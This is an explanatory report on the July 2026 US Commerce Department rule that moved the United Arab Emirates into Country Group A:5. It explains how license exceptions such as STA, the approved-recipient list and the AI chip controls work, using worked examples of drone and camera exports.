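# The July 2026 Upgrade of the United Arab Emirates in US Export Controls: Military, Space and Other Technology Beyond AI Chips

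## How does the United States decide which countries can receive sensitive technology?

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is the largest US trading partner in the Middle East. Much of what it might want to buy from American companies, including drones, satellites and equipment for nuclear power plants, falls under US export controls, which require exporters to get the government's permission before sending sensitive items abroad. On July 10, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs many of these controls, moved the UAE into the group of countries that receive the most favorable treatment.

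Whether a shipment of sensitive technology needs US permission depends on the item, the destination, the user and the use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has a separate set of lists or rules for each, so there is no single list of countries that may receive such technology. A country can rank well on one list and badly on another, as the UAE did for years.

### Two sets of rules

The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and other defense articles on the US Munitions List, and related services. BIS, part of the Commerce Department, runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use items (products, software and technology with both civilian and military uses) and some less sensitive military items. A single kind of product, such as firearms, can be divided between the two. Under a note to the Munitions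 List, the Commerce Department controls shotguns and some large-caliber rifles.

BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, applies them to every item in the United States and every US-origin item anywhere in the world. They also cover foreign-made goods that contain enough controlled American content, which for most destinations means more than 25 percent of the value. The EAR do not cover items that another agency exclusively controls. For example, the Department of Energy controls technology for producing special nuclear material, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission controls certain reactor equipment. The EAR also exclude goods that the Pentagon sells to foreign governments under the Foreign Military Sales program. The July 2026 rule amended only the EAR, so it did not change these other systems.

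An item can fall under the EAR and still need no license. Most ordinary goods are not on BIS's list of controlled items. They are labeled EAR99, and exporters can usually ship them without a license unless the buyer or use is restricted or the destination is under embargo.

### What counts as an export

Suppose a company in Texas builds a civilian drone that can fly for five hours, cover 400 kilometers and carry 50 kilograms. Sending it to a customer in Abu Dhabi is an export. If the customer later sends it to Egypt, that is a reexport, a shipment from one foreign country to another, and US rules still apply. If a government agency in Abu Dhabi instead hands it to a private survey firm there, BIS treats this as an in-country transfer, a change of end user or end use within the same foreign country. If the exporter routes the drone through a third country, BIS still goes by the final destination.

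Sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. When the Texas company shows controlled design data to an Emirati engineer working in its office, it has made a deemed export to the UAE. Talking about the data or letting the engineer look at a drawing can be enough. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports*, the organizations that typically need licenses for deemed exports include universities, high-technology research institutions and biochemical firms. The rule does not apply to foreigners who hold US permanent residence.

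### One drone, step by step

The exporter first finds the drone on the Commerce Control List, BIS's catalogue of controlled items. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and a long-range civilian drone belongs under 9A012. BIS's *Part 738*, the official guide to the list, explains how to read the number. The 9 stands for aerospace and propulsion, the last of ten categories that begin with nuclear materials at 0. The A means finished equipment and components, as opposed to production equipment (B), materials (C), software (D) or technology (E). The last three digits indicate the main reason for control: 000 to 099 for national security, the 100s for missile technology, the 200s for nuclear nonproliferation and the 300s for chemical and biological weapons. The 600s cover military items, many of which were once on the Munitions List.

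BIS can control an item for several reasons, but the item's number shows only the highest-ranking one. The drone's number, 012, starts with 0 for national security, even though BIS also controls the drone as missile technology. A neighboring entry, 9A120, covers drones that can spray more than 20 liters of liquid or powder as an aerosol. BIS controls those for missile reasons but not for national security, so their number, 120, starts with 1.

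Six reasons for control matter most for the UAE. National security controls apply to items that could strengthen another country's armed forces, and regional stability controls apply to items that could upset a military balance. The missile technology, chemical and biological weapons, and nuclear nonproliferation controls cover what their names suggest. Crime control covers police and detention equipment that the buyer's own authorities might abuse.

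The Texas drone falls under two of the six, and also under a general anti-terrorism control that applies to the whole entry. The national security control applies because of the drone's endurance. BIS rewrote the entry in August 2026 so that this control now generally begins at three hours of flight (Fox, 2026, *BIS Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports*). The strictest version of the control previously began at one hour, so a five-hour drone exceeds both the old and new thresholds. The missile control applies because of the drone's range. It starts at 300 kilometers regardless of payload, and the August rewrite kept it.

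The exporter then checks the drone's reasons for control against the Commerce Country Chart, which has a row for each country and sixteen columns for the different reasons. The shipment requires a license if there is an X in the buyer's row under any reason that applies to the drone. As of March 2026, the UAE's row had eleven Xs, compared with four for France and one for Australia. Until January 2026, exporters of drones controlled for missile technology reasons typically needed an individual license for every destination except Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, BIS wrote in the Federal Register (2026).

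### A requirement and an exception are different things

An exporter who finds an X can either apply to BIS for a license, which officials grant or refuse after reviewing that particular transaction, or use a license exception. BIS's *Part 740* defines a license exception as an authorization to export, under stated conditions, items that would otherwise require a license. Because the regulations already contain this permission, the exporter checks the conditions, enters the right code in the export filing and keeps the records. By using the exception, the exporter certifies that the shipment meets its conditions.

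BIS tells exporters to look at exceptions only after they have established that a license is required, and each requirement needs an exception that overcomes it. BIS's guide gives the example of a fictional item worth $10,000 being shipped to Chad. The chart shows an X for national security, so the exporter needs a license or an exception. The exporter can't use LVS, the exception for shipments of limited value, because the item's entry caps it at $5,000. Another exception, GBS, is available because the entry allows it and national security is the only control that requires a license for Chad.

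The Texas drone would not qualify for GBS, which applies only where national security is the sole reason for the license requirement, because the drone has a missile requirement as well. Its control list entry also rules out both LVS and GBS. Two other exceptions come closer to applying. License Exception TMP allows temporary exports, including for display at an exhibition. License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) has covered drones of this kind since January 2026, provided that they cannot carry 500 kilograms as far as 300 kilometers. BIS reserves the widest form of STA for a favored group of countries.

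License exceptions do not remove the X from the chart. If a shipment doesn't meet an exception's conditions, the license requirement applies. BIS can also revise, suspend or revoke an exception without notice, and can order back a shipment already on its way. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs noted in *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) that press reports had described military goods and satellites as license-free for the UAE, although the July rule had only widened access to exceptions and left the underlying license requirements in place.

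### The country groups

The chart determines whether an exporter needs a license. A second set of lists, the Country Groups, largely determines which exceptions are available. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups* sorts destinations into four groups now in use: A, B, D and E.

Group A is for partners. Columns A:1 to A:4 are based on membership of four international export control arrangements. A:5 and A:6 have no titles and exist mainly for the STA exception. The exception is broadest for A:5, which is mostly NATO members and other close allies, and narrower for A:6, which includes Israel, Singapore and Taiwan.

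Group B is much larger and includes most of the world, though not China, Russia or Iran. Exports to its members can qualify for several commonly used license exceptions, including LVS and GBS. Membership is not a sign of great trust, since the group includes Afghanistan and Somalia.

Group D lists destinations of concern, with columns for national security (D:1), nuclear (D:2), chemical and biological (D:3), missile technology (D:4) and US arms embargoes (D:5). D:5 is the most restrictive, and exporters can't use nearly any license exception to send military items or spacecraft to countries in it. BIS takes the membership of D:5 from the State Department's list of embargoed countries, which includes China, Russia and Iran. The UAE was listed only in D:3 and D:4, so the formal concern was about weapons of mass destruction and the means to deliver them, and American companies could still sell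 it military equipment under license.

Group E, finally, holds the few countries under the broadest restrictions: Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria.

The groups overlap. Israel, for example, is in A, B and D. Being in a favorable group does not remove the restrictions of another, so an exporter has to check each license exception against every group that affects it.

### The four regimes behind the columns

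Many of these columns come from four multilateral export control regimes, which are informal groups of states that agree on common lists of sensitive items and control them under their own national laws. The table lists each regime with its closest equivalents in the US system.

| Regime | What it covers | Reason for control | Group A column | Nearest Group D column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Conventional arms and dual-use goods and technology | National security | A:1 | D:1 |
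| Missile Technology Control Regime | Missiles, rockets and drones that could deliver weapons of mass destruction, with their parts and technology | Missile technology | A:2 | D:4 |
| Australia Group | Chemicals, pathogens and equipment usable for chemical or biological weapons | Chemical and biological weapons | A:3 | D:3 |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Nuclear material, reactors and related equipment, and dual-use items usable for nuclear weapons | Nuclear nonproliferation | A:4 | D:2 |

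The missile regime is the relevant one for the drone. Its strictest label, Category I, applies to systems with a range of at least 300 kilometers and a payload of at least 500 kilograms, according to BIS's *Change to the License Review Policy for Unmanned Aerial Systems*. The Texas drone meets the range threshold but not the payload threshold, so it stays below Category I but remains under missile controls. The limit on STA uses the same two numbers.

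Membership of a regime helps a country's standing in Washington but does not determine it. BIS excludes Russia from A:1, A:2 and A:4 although Russia belongs to the three corresponding regimes, and China from A:4 although China belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The UAE belongs to none of the four regimes and was not in Group A before July 2026.

### Where the UAE stood before July 10, 2026

That left the UAE in Group B and in two of the restrictive Group D categories. BIS described the result in the Federal Register notice announcing the change, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*.

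Group B gave the country three main exceptions, all modest. Exporters could use GBS for goods under the milder of the two national security controls. They could use LVS for small orders of some goods under national security or chemical and biological controls, but each customer's orders in a year could total at most twelve times the limit for a single order. They could use TSR for some software and technology controlled only for national security reasons, if the customer promised in writing not to pass the material to certain countries without US permission.

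The UAE's placement in Country Groups D:3 and D:4 removed or restricted other license exceptions, chiefly for items under missile or chemical and biological controls. TMP could not be used for such items in transit through the United States to the UAE or sent there temporarily for marketing or display. The exceptions for shipments to governments (GOV) and for certain reexports (APR) were generally unavailable. BIS also restricted the exceptions for unrestricted technology and software (TSU) and for aircraft, vessels and spacecraft (AVS) when missile-controlled items were involved.

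Besides affecting the exceptions, the D:4 listing triggered an end-use rule. An item that normally needed no license could require one if the exporter knew it was meant for a rocket or drone in the UAE with a range of 300 kilometers or more. Similar limits applied to Americans who supported such projects. D:4 was also one of the groups for which BIS was still enforcing its license requirement for high-end AI chips.

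Arnold & Porter's *Moving up the Country Ladder* (2026) called this a "mixed signal" because the regulations treated a close security partner as a serious diversion risk, meaning that goods sent there might reach users the United States had not approved. That reading goes a little further than the column titles, which name types of weapons and do not mention diversion. Still, the rules were awkward for a close partner. In an example from BIS, an American company could not use TMP to send a drone subject to missile technology controls to a defense trade show in the UAE, even just to display it.

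The exhibition clause lets an exporter show goods almost anywhere for up to 120 days at one site, so long as the company keeps ownership and control of them and brings them home afterward. However, a general restriction on missile-controlled items allows such displays only in countries outside D:4 and D:5. The Texas company could therefore have shown its drone in Singapore under the exception, but it had to apply for a license to exhibit it in Abu Dhabi for a week.

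## What did the July 2026 rule change, and what did it leave in place?

Since July 10, 2026, the Texas company has been able to show its drone at a trade fair in Abu Dhabi without applying for a license. It can now also ship the drone to the UAE's Ministry of Defense under a license exception, but it still needs a license to sell it to a private Emirati survey firm.

BIS released the rule on July 10, 2026, made it effective the same day and published it four days later, at 91 FR 43034. The rule moves the UAE out of Country Groups D:3 and D:4 and into A:5. It also creates a list of approved recipients, Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the EAR, and limits the most valuable part of the new status to recipients on that list. Further amendments keep a license requirement for AI chips going to anyone in the UAE whom BIS has not approved to receive them.

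### Out of D:3 and D:4

The UAE's removal from the two restrictive groups widened seven license exceptions for the country. The table draws on Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026).

| Exception | What it is for | What became possible for the UAE |
|---|---|---|
| TMP | Temporary shipments, such as exhibits and tools | Showing missile-controlled items at trade fairs, bringing them as tools of the trade, and moving more items in transit through the United States |
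| GOV | Governments and international inspectors | Some missile-controlled shipments for the US government, and some equipment for nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors |
| TSU | Operating instructions, sales material and software updates | A wider range of missile-controlled material |
| AVS | Visiting aircraft, vessels and spacecraft, and their spare parts | A wider range of missile-controlled items |
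| APR | Reexports from one foreign country to another | Missile-controlled items, and some goods coming from countries in A:1 |
| ACE | Cybersecurity tools | Certain exports to government users |
| BAG | Travelers' baggage | Unaccompanied baggage containing certain controlled items |

For missile-controlled goods, eCFR's *Restrictions on all License Exceptions* allows only the part of License Exception GOV that serves the US government, so an Emirati agency can't use GOV to order such goods for itself.

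None of the seven exceptions depends on the approved list, because the restriction that BIS added applies only to STA. Squire Patton Boggs's statement that an unlisted Emirati company gains nothing from the reclassification is therefore further from the text than Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE*, which notes that private users in the UAE may now qualify for some of the other exceptions. For example, an American engineer can bring an instrument controlled for missile technology reasons to a private customer's site for the engineer's own use. The gains are modest, because none of the seven is a general permission to sell controlled goods to Emirati buyers.

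Leaving D:4 also lifted the special end-use limits on rocket and drone projects in the UAE.

### Into A:5, with a footnote

The UAE's new row in the Country Group A table has a single X, under A:5, and a footnote. The footnote refers to a new paragraph, section 740.2(a)(26), which bars exporters from using STA for the UAE unless the list shows that BIS has approved the ultimate consignee and every end user for STA. The ultimate consignee is the party abroad that finally receives the goods, and an end user is whoever uses them.

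Other parties to the sale do not have to be on the list. An Emirati trading company can place the order and a freight company can handle the goods on the way, provided that every final recipient and user has approval. But for military items, each of these other parties, including the purchaser, must have appeared on an earlier US license or similar approval. Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (2026) warned exporters to check other names as well as the primary recipient's.

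For STA, the list so far consists of UAE government agencies and eight American technology companies with their subsidiaries. BIS also listed two Emirati AI companies, but only for chips.

A:5 status has some effects beyond STA. Exporters generally can't use any license exception for military items if the contract includes $14 million or more of major defense equipment, but for countries in A:5 the threshold is $25 million.

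The change can also affect Emirati investors. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments in American businesses for security risks, requires a filing for some deals involving technology that would need an export license. That requirement may no longer apply if the investor could receive the technology under STA. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) concluded that the UAE government appears to be the only Emirati investor that benefits for now.

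### How STA works

Section 740.20 of the EAR sets out the conditions for using STA. eCFR's *License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA)* reproduces the section as it stood in August 2026.

The exporter first checks why BIS controls the item. For A:5 countries, STA covers national security, chemical and biological weapons, nuclear nonproliferation, regional stability, crime control and "significant items", a small category of aircraft engine technology. The exporter can use STA only if it covers every reason that triggers a license requirement.

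Missile technology is nearly always ineligible for STA. The only exceptions are drones and unmanned airships that fall below Category I, as the Texas drone does. STA is also unavailable for anything that BIS controls for encryption, secret listening, chemical weapons or short supply.

Next, the exporter checks the item's classification number against a list of exclusions, because an item can have an eligible reason for control and still be excluded. BIS excludes many firearms, some dangerous pathogens and toxins, the detectors inside infrared sensors and some of the most advanced jet engine technology.

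If the item qualifies and the buyer and users are on the approved list, the exporter gives the consignee the item's ECCN and obtains a signed statement before shipping. In the statement, the consignee acknowledges that the goods are coming under STA, promises not to pass them to a prohibited destination, use or user, and agrees to give the US government its records on request. For military and space items, private consignees must also agree to let American officials check how they use the goods. Government agencies in A:5 countries do not have to sign.

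With each shipment, the exporter sends written notice that STA applies. It also keeps a log matching shipments to statements and reports the export in the Automated Export System, the government's electronic filing system, as it would for a licensed shipment.

The conditions still apply after delivery. A consignee that passes the item on under STA has to get a new statement from the next recipient. It also can't use the main provisions of the APR exception to send the item to a third country.

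### One camera, three buyers

Suppose an American manufacturer receives three orders from the UAE for the same thermal imaging camera, which BIS controls for national security and regional stability reasons. The Country Chart requires a license for all three shipments. License Exception STA can cover items controlled for those reasons, so whether the manufacturer can ship each order without a license depends on the buyer.

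The first order comes from the Ministry of Defense, which is on the approved list as a government agency. The manufacturer tells the ministry the camera's ECCN, sends the notice, files the export and keeps its records. The ministry does not sign anything, and no official in Washington reviews the sale beforehand.

Microsoft's Emirati subsidiary places the second order, for a camera to guard a data center. BIS expected such purchases. Its Federal Register notice mentions thermal cameras as security equipment that the listed American companies could receive. The subsidiary must sign the consignee statement, and every end user must be on the list. If an unlisted local partner were to operate the camera as its end user, the manufacturer could not use STA.

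The third buyer is a private Emirati security firm that is not on the list. The manufacturer has to apply for a license unless the shipment qualifies for another exception. The firm can't avoid this requirement by having the ministry buy the camera for it. If the firm will use the camera, it is an end user, so the sale to the ministry fails the same test.

### Emirati engineers and controlled technology

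STA can also cover deemed exports and the equivalent disclosures abroad. For these, the company tells the recipient in writing that US rules limit further disclosure, instead of supplying an ECCN, a statement and a shipment notice. A nondisclosure agreement can serve this purpose, but the restrictions must not expire when the agreement does.

BIS included deemed exports to UAE nationals among the benefits for the Emirati government and approved companies. It did not explain how the approved-list test works for an Emirati who works for an unlisted American company, such as the engineer in the Texas drone maker's office. The law firms' summaries do not settle the question. Squire Patton Boggs referred to "UAE approved nationals", while *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, by Egan, Leiter and colleagues, says the benefit covers UAE nationals if the exporter meets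 all the conditions of STA. A cautious employer would ask BIS or apply for a license.

STA's missile provision covers only finished drones and airships. If BIS controls a drone's design data for missile reasons, the Texas company can't use STA to share the data with the engineer, no matter who the employer is.

### What stayed in place

BIS did not change the UAE's row on the Country Chart. Its notice states that leaving D:3 and D:4 "does not remove any CCL-based license requirements", meaning those based on the Commerce Control List. The manufacturer has therefore exported a controlled item without authorization if it ships the camera under STA and an end user turns out not to be on the list.

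The controls in Part 744 of the EAR also remain, apart from the missile provisions tied to D:4. Part 744 restricts exports to particular users and for particular uses, often even when the item is ordinary. It includes the Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a license to receive specified items, and restrictions on exports for weapons of mass destruction. Approval under Supplement No. 8 does not override these controls, and exporters can't use STA in place of a Part 744 license. If an exporter knows that an approved recipient plans to pass an item to a company on the Entity List, the exporter still needs any license the listing requires.

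The ITAR did not change either. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* noted that the State Department had published no similar exemption for the UAE. A weapon on the Munitions List therefore still needs the same State Department authorization, even when the buyer is the Ministry of Defense.

The UAE did not join columns A:1 to A:4, and some benefits depend on those columns. For example, under BIS's chemical and biological controls, certain chemicals need no license when exported to members of the Australia Group, which are in A:3. An exporter can send these chemicals to France without a license or a license exception, but needs one or the other for the UAE.

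### What "license-free" means

BIS's July 10 press release, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), used the term "license-free" four times. It also specified that the benefit was for the UAE government and approved companies, but that detail was less widely repeated.

The Gulf News article *Major US boost for UAE*, by Ata, reported that the country had gained access to advanced military, space and AI technologies and joined America's most trusted partners. Its headline and summary did not mention the approved list. *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales* (Hawkins, 2026) was more exact, reporting that the Emirati government could get a wide range of sensitive technology without a license. The Reuters headline in Gulf Times, *US makes it easier to export certain military items* (2026), avoided the problem by saying only that exports would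 become easier.

Part of the confusion comes from BIS's use of one term for two legal arrangements. Under the amended regulation, a license "is not required" for AI chips when all the recipients have approval. For a military part or a thermal camera, the license requirement remains, but exporters can use STA instead of a license if they meet all the conditions described above. In both cases, "without an individual license" is accurate but "decontrolled" is wrong, since the items remain under the EAR and the end-use controls still apply.

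### Fifty applications a year

BIS expects the wider exceptions to reduce license applications by about 50 a year, which it estimates will save 25 hours of work and $950.

The hours saved are few because BIS counts only the time spent filling in and submitting an application, which it estimates at just under 30 minutes. It does not count the weeks a company may wait for an answer or the sales it may lose in the meantime. BIS also expects exporters to spend more time on paperwork for license exceptions, which averages 1.5 hours per submission. If each of the 50 applications became a single use of an exception, exporters would spend 75 hours on that paperwork and save about 25 hours on applications. BIS did not forecast how often exporters will use the exceptions, so the net change in hours is unknown.

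The estimate suggests that the immediate relief covers few transactions, which is hard to reconcile with how some law firms described the change. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Eases Export Controls on the UAE* (2026) called it one of the most significant expansions of licensing flexibility for a Middle Eastern partner in recent years. Egan and colleagues expected "potentially significant quantities" of additional exports.

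The two views can both be right, because a count of applications is a poor measure of trade. One application can cover a single instrument or several years of deliveries worth millions of dollars. BIS published no value for the 50 applications and no total for the UAE to compare them with. It made the estimate to comply with a law on government paperwork, which does not require a forecast of exports.

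BIS also attributes the reduction to the license exceptions. The figure therefore seems to exclude chip shipments to approved recipients, which no longer need a license and which Egan and colleagues had particularly in mind. It also doesn't count companies that never applied under the old rules but might now sell to the Emirati government. For technology other than chips, the figure is a reasonable guide to how much existing licensing work will go away, but it is weak evidence of how much trade will follow.

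### Trust in named recipients

When BIS created STA, it based the exception on the destination. BIS's *Export Control Reform Initiative* (2011) described STA as a permission for places that "pose relatively low risk" of the misuse that licensing is meant to prevent. An American supplier can use STA to ship to a private company in Germany because Germany is an eligible destination. The company has to sign the statement and meet the other conditions, but it does not have to apply for a place on a list first.

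The UAE lacks the usual basis for that standing because it belongs to none of the four multilateral export control regimes. Even India had joined three of them by the time it entered A:5 in 2018. Squire Patton Boggs described the approved list as a way to make up for this, with BIS vetting particular recipients in the UAE instead of trusting the state as a whole, as it does for most A:5 countries.

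There is a case for using a list, because the UAE is a trading hub and full A:5 treatment would have let exporters use STA for any trading company there that met the ordinary conditions. The list lets Washington supply the Emirati armed forces more easily without extending the same treatment to all of those companies. But private Emirati companies, including careful ones, stay off the list until BIS approves them individually. An unlisted firm in Abu Dhabi is therefore worse off under STA than a comparable firm in Singapore. Singapore is only in A:6, for which STA covers less technology, but firms there do not need to be on a list.

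Morgan Lewis expects the arrangement to become the template for other Gulf or strategic partners. Squire Patton Boggs says the model may recur, but notes that nothing in the rule indicates whether BIS intends to use it elsewhere.

### How easily BIS could reverse it

The UAE's status rests on a regulation, not a treaty or an act of Congress. BIS could delete the X under A:5, remove a name from the approved list or narrow the exception. It would not have to propose the change first or invite comments, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such rules from the usual procedure. BIS relied on that exemption to adopt the upgrade in July without publishing a proposal.

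BIS can change export controls quickly, as it did with another rule. In September 2025, it extended certain restrictions to the affiliates of companies on its lists, and in November it suspended that rule for a year. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then prolonged the suspension by two months, again without prior notice or comment, and took effect on the day the first suspension was due to end.

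In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a chip rule that took effect on November 19, BIS also listed "downgrading the country's status" among the possible consequences for governments that tolerate evasion of the new controls. The warning was general, and the UAE was not among the five countries BIS singled out in the rule for a higher risk of diversion. Still, an American supplier that relies on STA when signing a five-year contract with the Ministry of Defense would be wise to decide in advance what happens if it needs a license in year two.

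## Who in the UAE can use the new status?

The Ministry of Defense can buy under STA because it is on BIS's approved list, but most potential customers in the UAE are not on it. BIS published the list, Supplement No. 8, with the July rule in the Federal Register. Each listed recipient is permitted to receive goods under STA, AI chips without a license, or both.

| Recipient | STA | AI chips without a license | Limits |
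|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense and Armed Forces | Yes | Yes | Does not extend to state-owned corporations, contractors or grantees |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | No expiry date |
| G42, including G42 Cloud Technology | No | Yes | Expires on April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise |
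| Core42 | No | Yes | Expires on April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise |
| MGX (not on the list) | No | No | BIS intends to review license applications for semiconductors and servers favorably |
| State-owned corporations and all other companies (not on the list) | No | No | Can apply for approval |

G42 is an AI and cloud computing company in Abu Dhabi, and Core42 is its subsidiary for AI infrastructure. MGX is a state-backed investment firm. "AI chips" in the table refers to "advanced computing items" in the regulations, which also include servers containing the chips and related software and technology. Companies not on the list can still buy controlled goods, but the exporter needs a license or one of the other exceptions.

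CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* (2026), an unofficial copy of the list checked on August 26, had the same ten company entries as in July. The lack of additions is weak evidence about demand, because under the rule's timetable a company that applied on July 10 might not have learned the outcome until August 14, and BIS would then still have had to publish the addition.

### Ministries qualify, state companies do not

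BIS approved government agencies as a class, naming only the Ministry of Defense and Armed Forces. This is straightforward for a federal ministry. But each of the UAE's seven emirates also has its own government, and BIS did not specify whether the approval includes those governments' agencies, such as Dubai Police, so a supplier of controlled police equipment would have good reason to ask.

The exclusion of state-owned corporations matters more because state companies run much of the UAE's heavy industry. The Abu Dhabi National Oil Company produces oil and gas, for example, and EDGE Group makes weapons. BIS presented STA as a way to export equipment for oil and gas, desalination and nuclear power, but many companies that would use this equipment cannot receive it under STA until BIS approves them. Latham & Watkins warned exporters not to assume that the government's approval covers commercial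 companies with links to the state.

A contractor can't rely on a ministry's approval either. If the Ministry of Defense buys the Texas company's drone and hires a private company to fly it, that company is an end user and needs its own approval. It is less clear whether a repair shop that keeps the drone for a month needs approval, and BIS did not address this in the rule.

The same limit applies to grantees. A private laboratory that buys a controlled instrument with a government grant is treated the same as one that spends its own money.

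### Why Microsoft needs permission for a camera

The eight American companies are on the list because of their data centers, which need more than chips. BIS expected the companies to use STA for thermal cameras and "certain other relevant CCL items" needed to build data centers in the UAE, but it did not name the other items. If the permission had covered only chips, Microsoft, for example, would still have needed a license for the thermal cameras guarding a data center in Abu Dhabi.

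But BIS did not limit the companies to that purpose. It approved them for "full use" of STA, the same phrase it used for the government. The exception's conditions still apply, including the stricter ones for military goods.

G42 and Core42, by contrast, can receive the servers but can't receive the cameras under STA. This could complicate shared projects. If G42 and Oracle jointly operated a data center, a supplier could ship servers for their joint use without a license, because both have approval for chips. But if guards from both companies were going to use the thermal cameras, the camera supplier couldn't rely on STA, because Oracle's approval to receive them does not extend to G42.

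BIS did not explain how it chose the eight, which do not include Nvidia or Anthropic. An American company does not need to be on the list to sell to the UAE, since the list covers only those who receive and use the goods. To receive STA goods or AI chips at its own operation in the country, it can apply the same way an Emirati firm does.

The exact name on the list also matters, because approval of an American company extends to its subsidiaries but not to its parent. For example, the list names Google LLC rather than its parent, Alphabet, so that entry doesn't cover Alphabet's other businesses, such as the driverless taxi company Waymo. BIS set no ownership threshold for subsidiaries in the rule, which leaves some doubt about whether joint ventures with Emirati partners qualify.

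The G42 entry is narrower still, naming one subsidiary, G42 Cloud Technology. Core42 has its own entry. For these Emirati companies, BIS did not add the general phrase about subsidiaries that it used for the American companies, so a supplier cannot assume that the approval covers other companies in the G42 group. The list has an address column to help exporters identify the right company, but BIS entered only "reserved" for G42 and Core42.

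### How to get on the list

The recipient company applies by asking BIS for an advisory opinion, a procedure that exporters ordinarily use to find out how the regulations apply to them. If the private survey firm in Abu Dhabi wants to buy the Texas company's drone under STA, the survey firm has to apply, though the Texas company can help it prepare.

The Commerce Secretary then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Commerce Secretary can approve the firm for STA, for chips or for both. BIS has another five days to notify the firm and, if it is approved, to start adding it to the list. If the survey firm applied on December 7, 2026, the Commerce Secretary should decide by January 6, 2027, and BIS should notify the firm by January 11.

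The firm could not use STA on January 11, though. It would have to wait until BIS amended the list, and BIS set no deadline for doing so.

BIS said it would judge requests case by case on national security and foreign policy grounds, including the applicant's "compliance capabilities and track record". The Defense Department normally has a say in export license decisions, but the Commerce Secretary does not have to consult the Defense Secretary on these requests. That may make decisions faster, but it also removes a required check by the department with the most obvious interest in where military goods end up.

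BIS has given applicants little guidance. It referred them to section 748.3(c) of the EAR, the general provision on advisory opinions, but the law firm Greenberg Traurig pointed out that this section does not specifically address such requests. Another law firm, Latham & Watkins, recommended sending documents on the company's compliance program, organizational structure and planned uses of the goods, though BIS could ask for something else.

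BIS also did not say in the rule whether it will give reasons for a refusal, how soon a rejected company can reapply, or what happens if the Commerce Secretary misses the 30-day deadline. It did not describe what an approved company must do to stay on the list, either.

Large companies may find these gaps easier to manage. Morgan Lewis noted that some in the UAE had already set up physical security, cybersecurity and anti-diversion measures to satisfy earlier US authorizations, and expected these measures to shape what Washington asks of others. A survey firm that wants two drones has no such program, and for a single purchase it may do better to let the Texas company apply for an ordinary license. A place on the list is more useful to a firm that expects to buy controlled goods repeatedly, because one approval would replace a series of applications.

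### AI chips

The United States approved chip sales to the UAE in November 2025, and the first shipment followed in May 2026, before the rule, when the UAE was still in D:4.

The move to A:5 could have let every ordinary buyer in the country get the most powerful chips without a license. BIS rules required a license for these chips worldwide, but BIS was enforcing the requirement only for destinations in D:1, D:4 or D:5 that were not also in A:5 or A:6, and for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. Once the UAE left D:4, BIS would not have enforced the requirement for ordinary Emirati buyers. BIS therefore kept the requirement for the UAE specifically and waived it only for approved recipients.

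BIS did so in two ways, as the law firm Baker McKenzie observed. For the less powerful of the controlled chips, it named the UAE in the regulation itself. For the most powerful ones, it only announced in the explanatory part of the notice that it would keep enforcing the worldwide requirement, which is a weaker legal basis.

That became more important on November 19, 2026, when BIS rewrote the rules on advanced chips and abolished the worldwide requirement. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule restored the earlier requirements for countries in D:1, D:4 and D:5 and added five more countries. The UAE is not in any of these groups or among the five, and BIS's summary of the November rule does not mention the UAE. An exporter with an unlisted Emirati customer for top-end chips should therefore check the amended regulation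 itself before relying on the July notice.

The November rule also limits what approved recipients can do with their chips. Exporters anywhere now need a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Approval under Supplement No. 8 does not override this requirement, which is in Part 744 of the EAR. If a chip supplier knew that G42 or Microsoft planned to rent that much capacity in Abu Dhabi to a Chinese company, it would need a license despite the listing.

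The control can also apply after delivery. A data center that starts with permitted customers and later takes on a large Chinese one needs a license for the change. Data centers that were already providing such services when the rule came out have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products.

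For chips, then, the approved list is the main benefit and A:5 status adds little, whereas exporters need both to use STA.

### MGX

MGX has neither permission. In the notice's only sentence on the firm, BIS says it "intends to favorably review" license applications involving MGX for exports of semiconductors and servers to the UAE.

An exporter still has to apply for each license. Greenberg Traurig wrote that one Emirati company "has received" favorable review, but BIS had only stated that it intended to give it. Morgan Lewis noted that BIS's statement does not appear as an authorization in the regulatory text. BIS could therefore abandon the policy without amending the regulations.

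The promise covers applications "involving" MGX, which could include deals in which the firm is an investor or buyer and another company uses the servers. It also refers to semiconductors in general, not only AI chips. It does not cover thermal cameras, drones or anything else MGX might want under STA.

Latham & Watkins saw the sentence as a sign that BIS may favor other Emirati companies through its licensing policy instead of adding them to the list. Outsiders would find this harder to follow, because Supplement No. 8 is public but the government generally keeps individual license decisions confidential.

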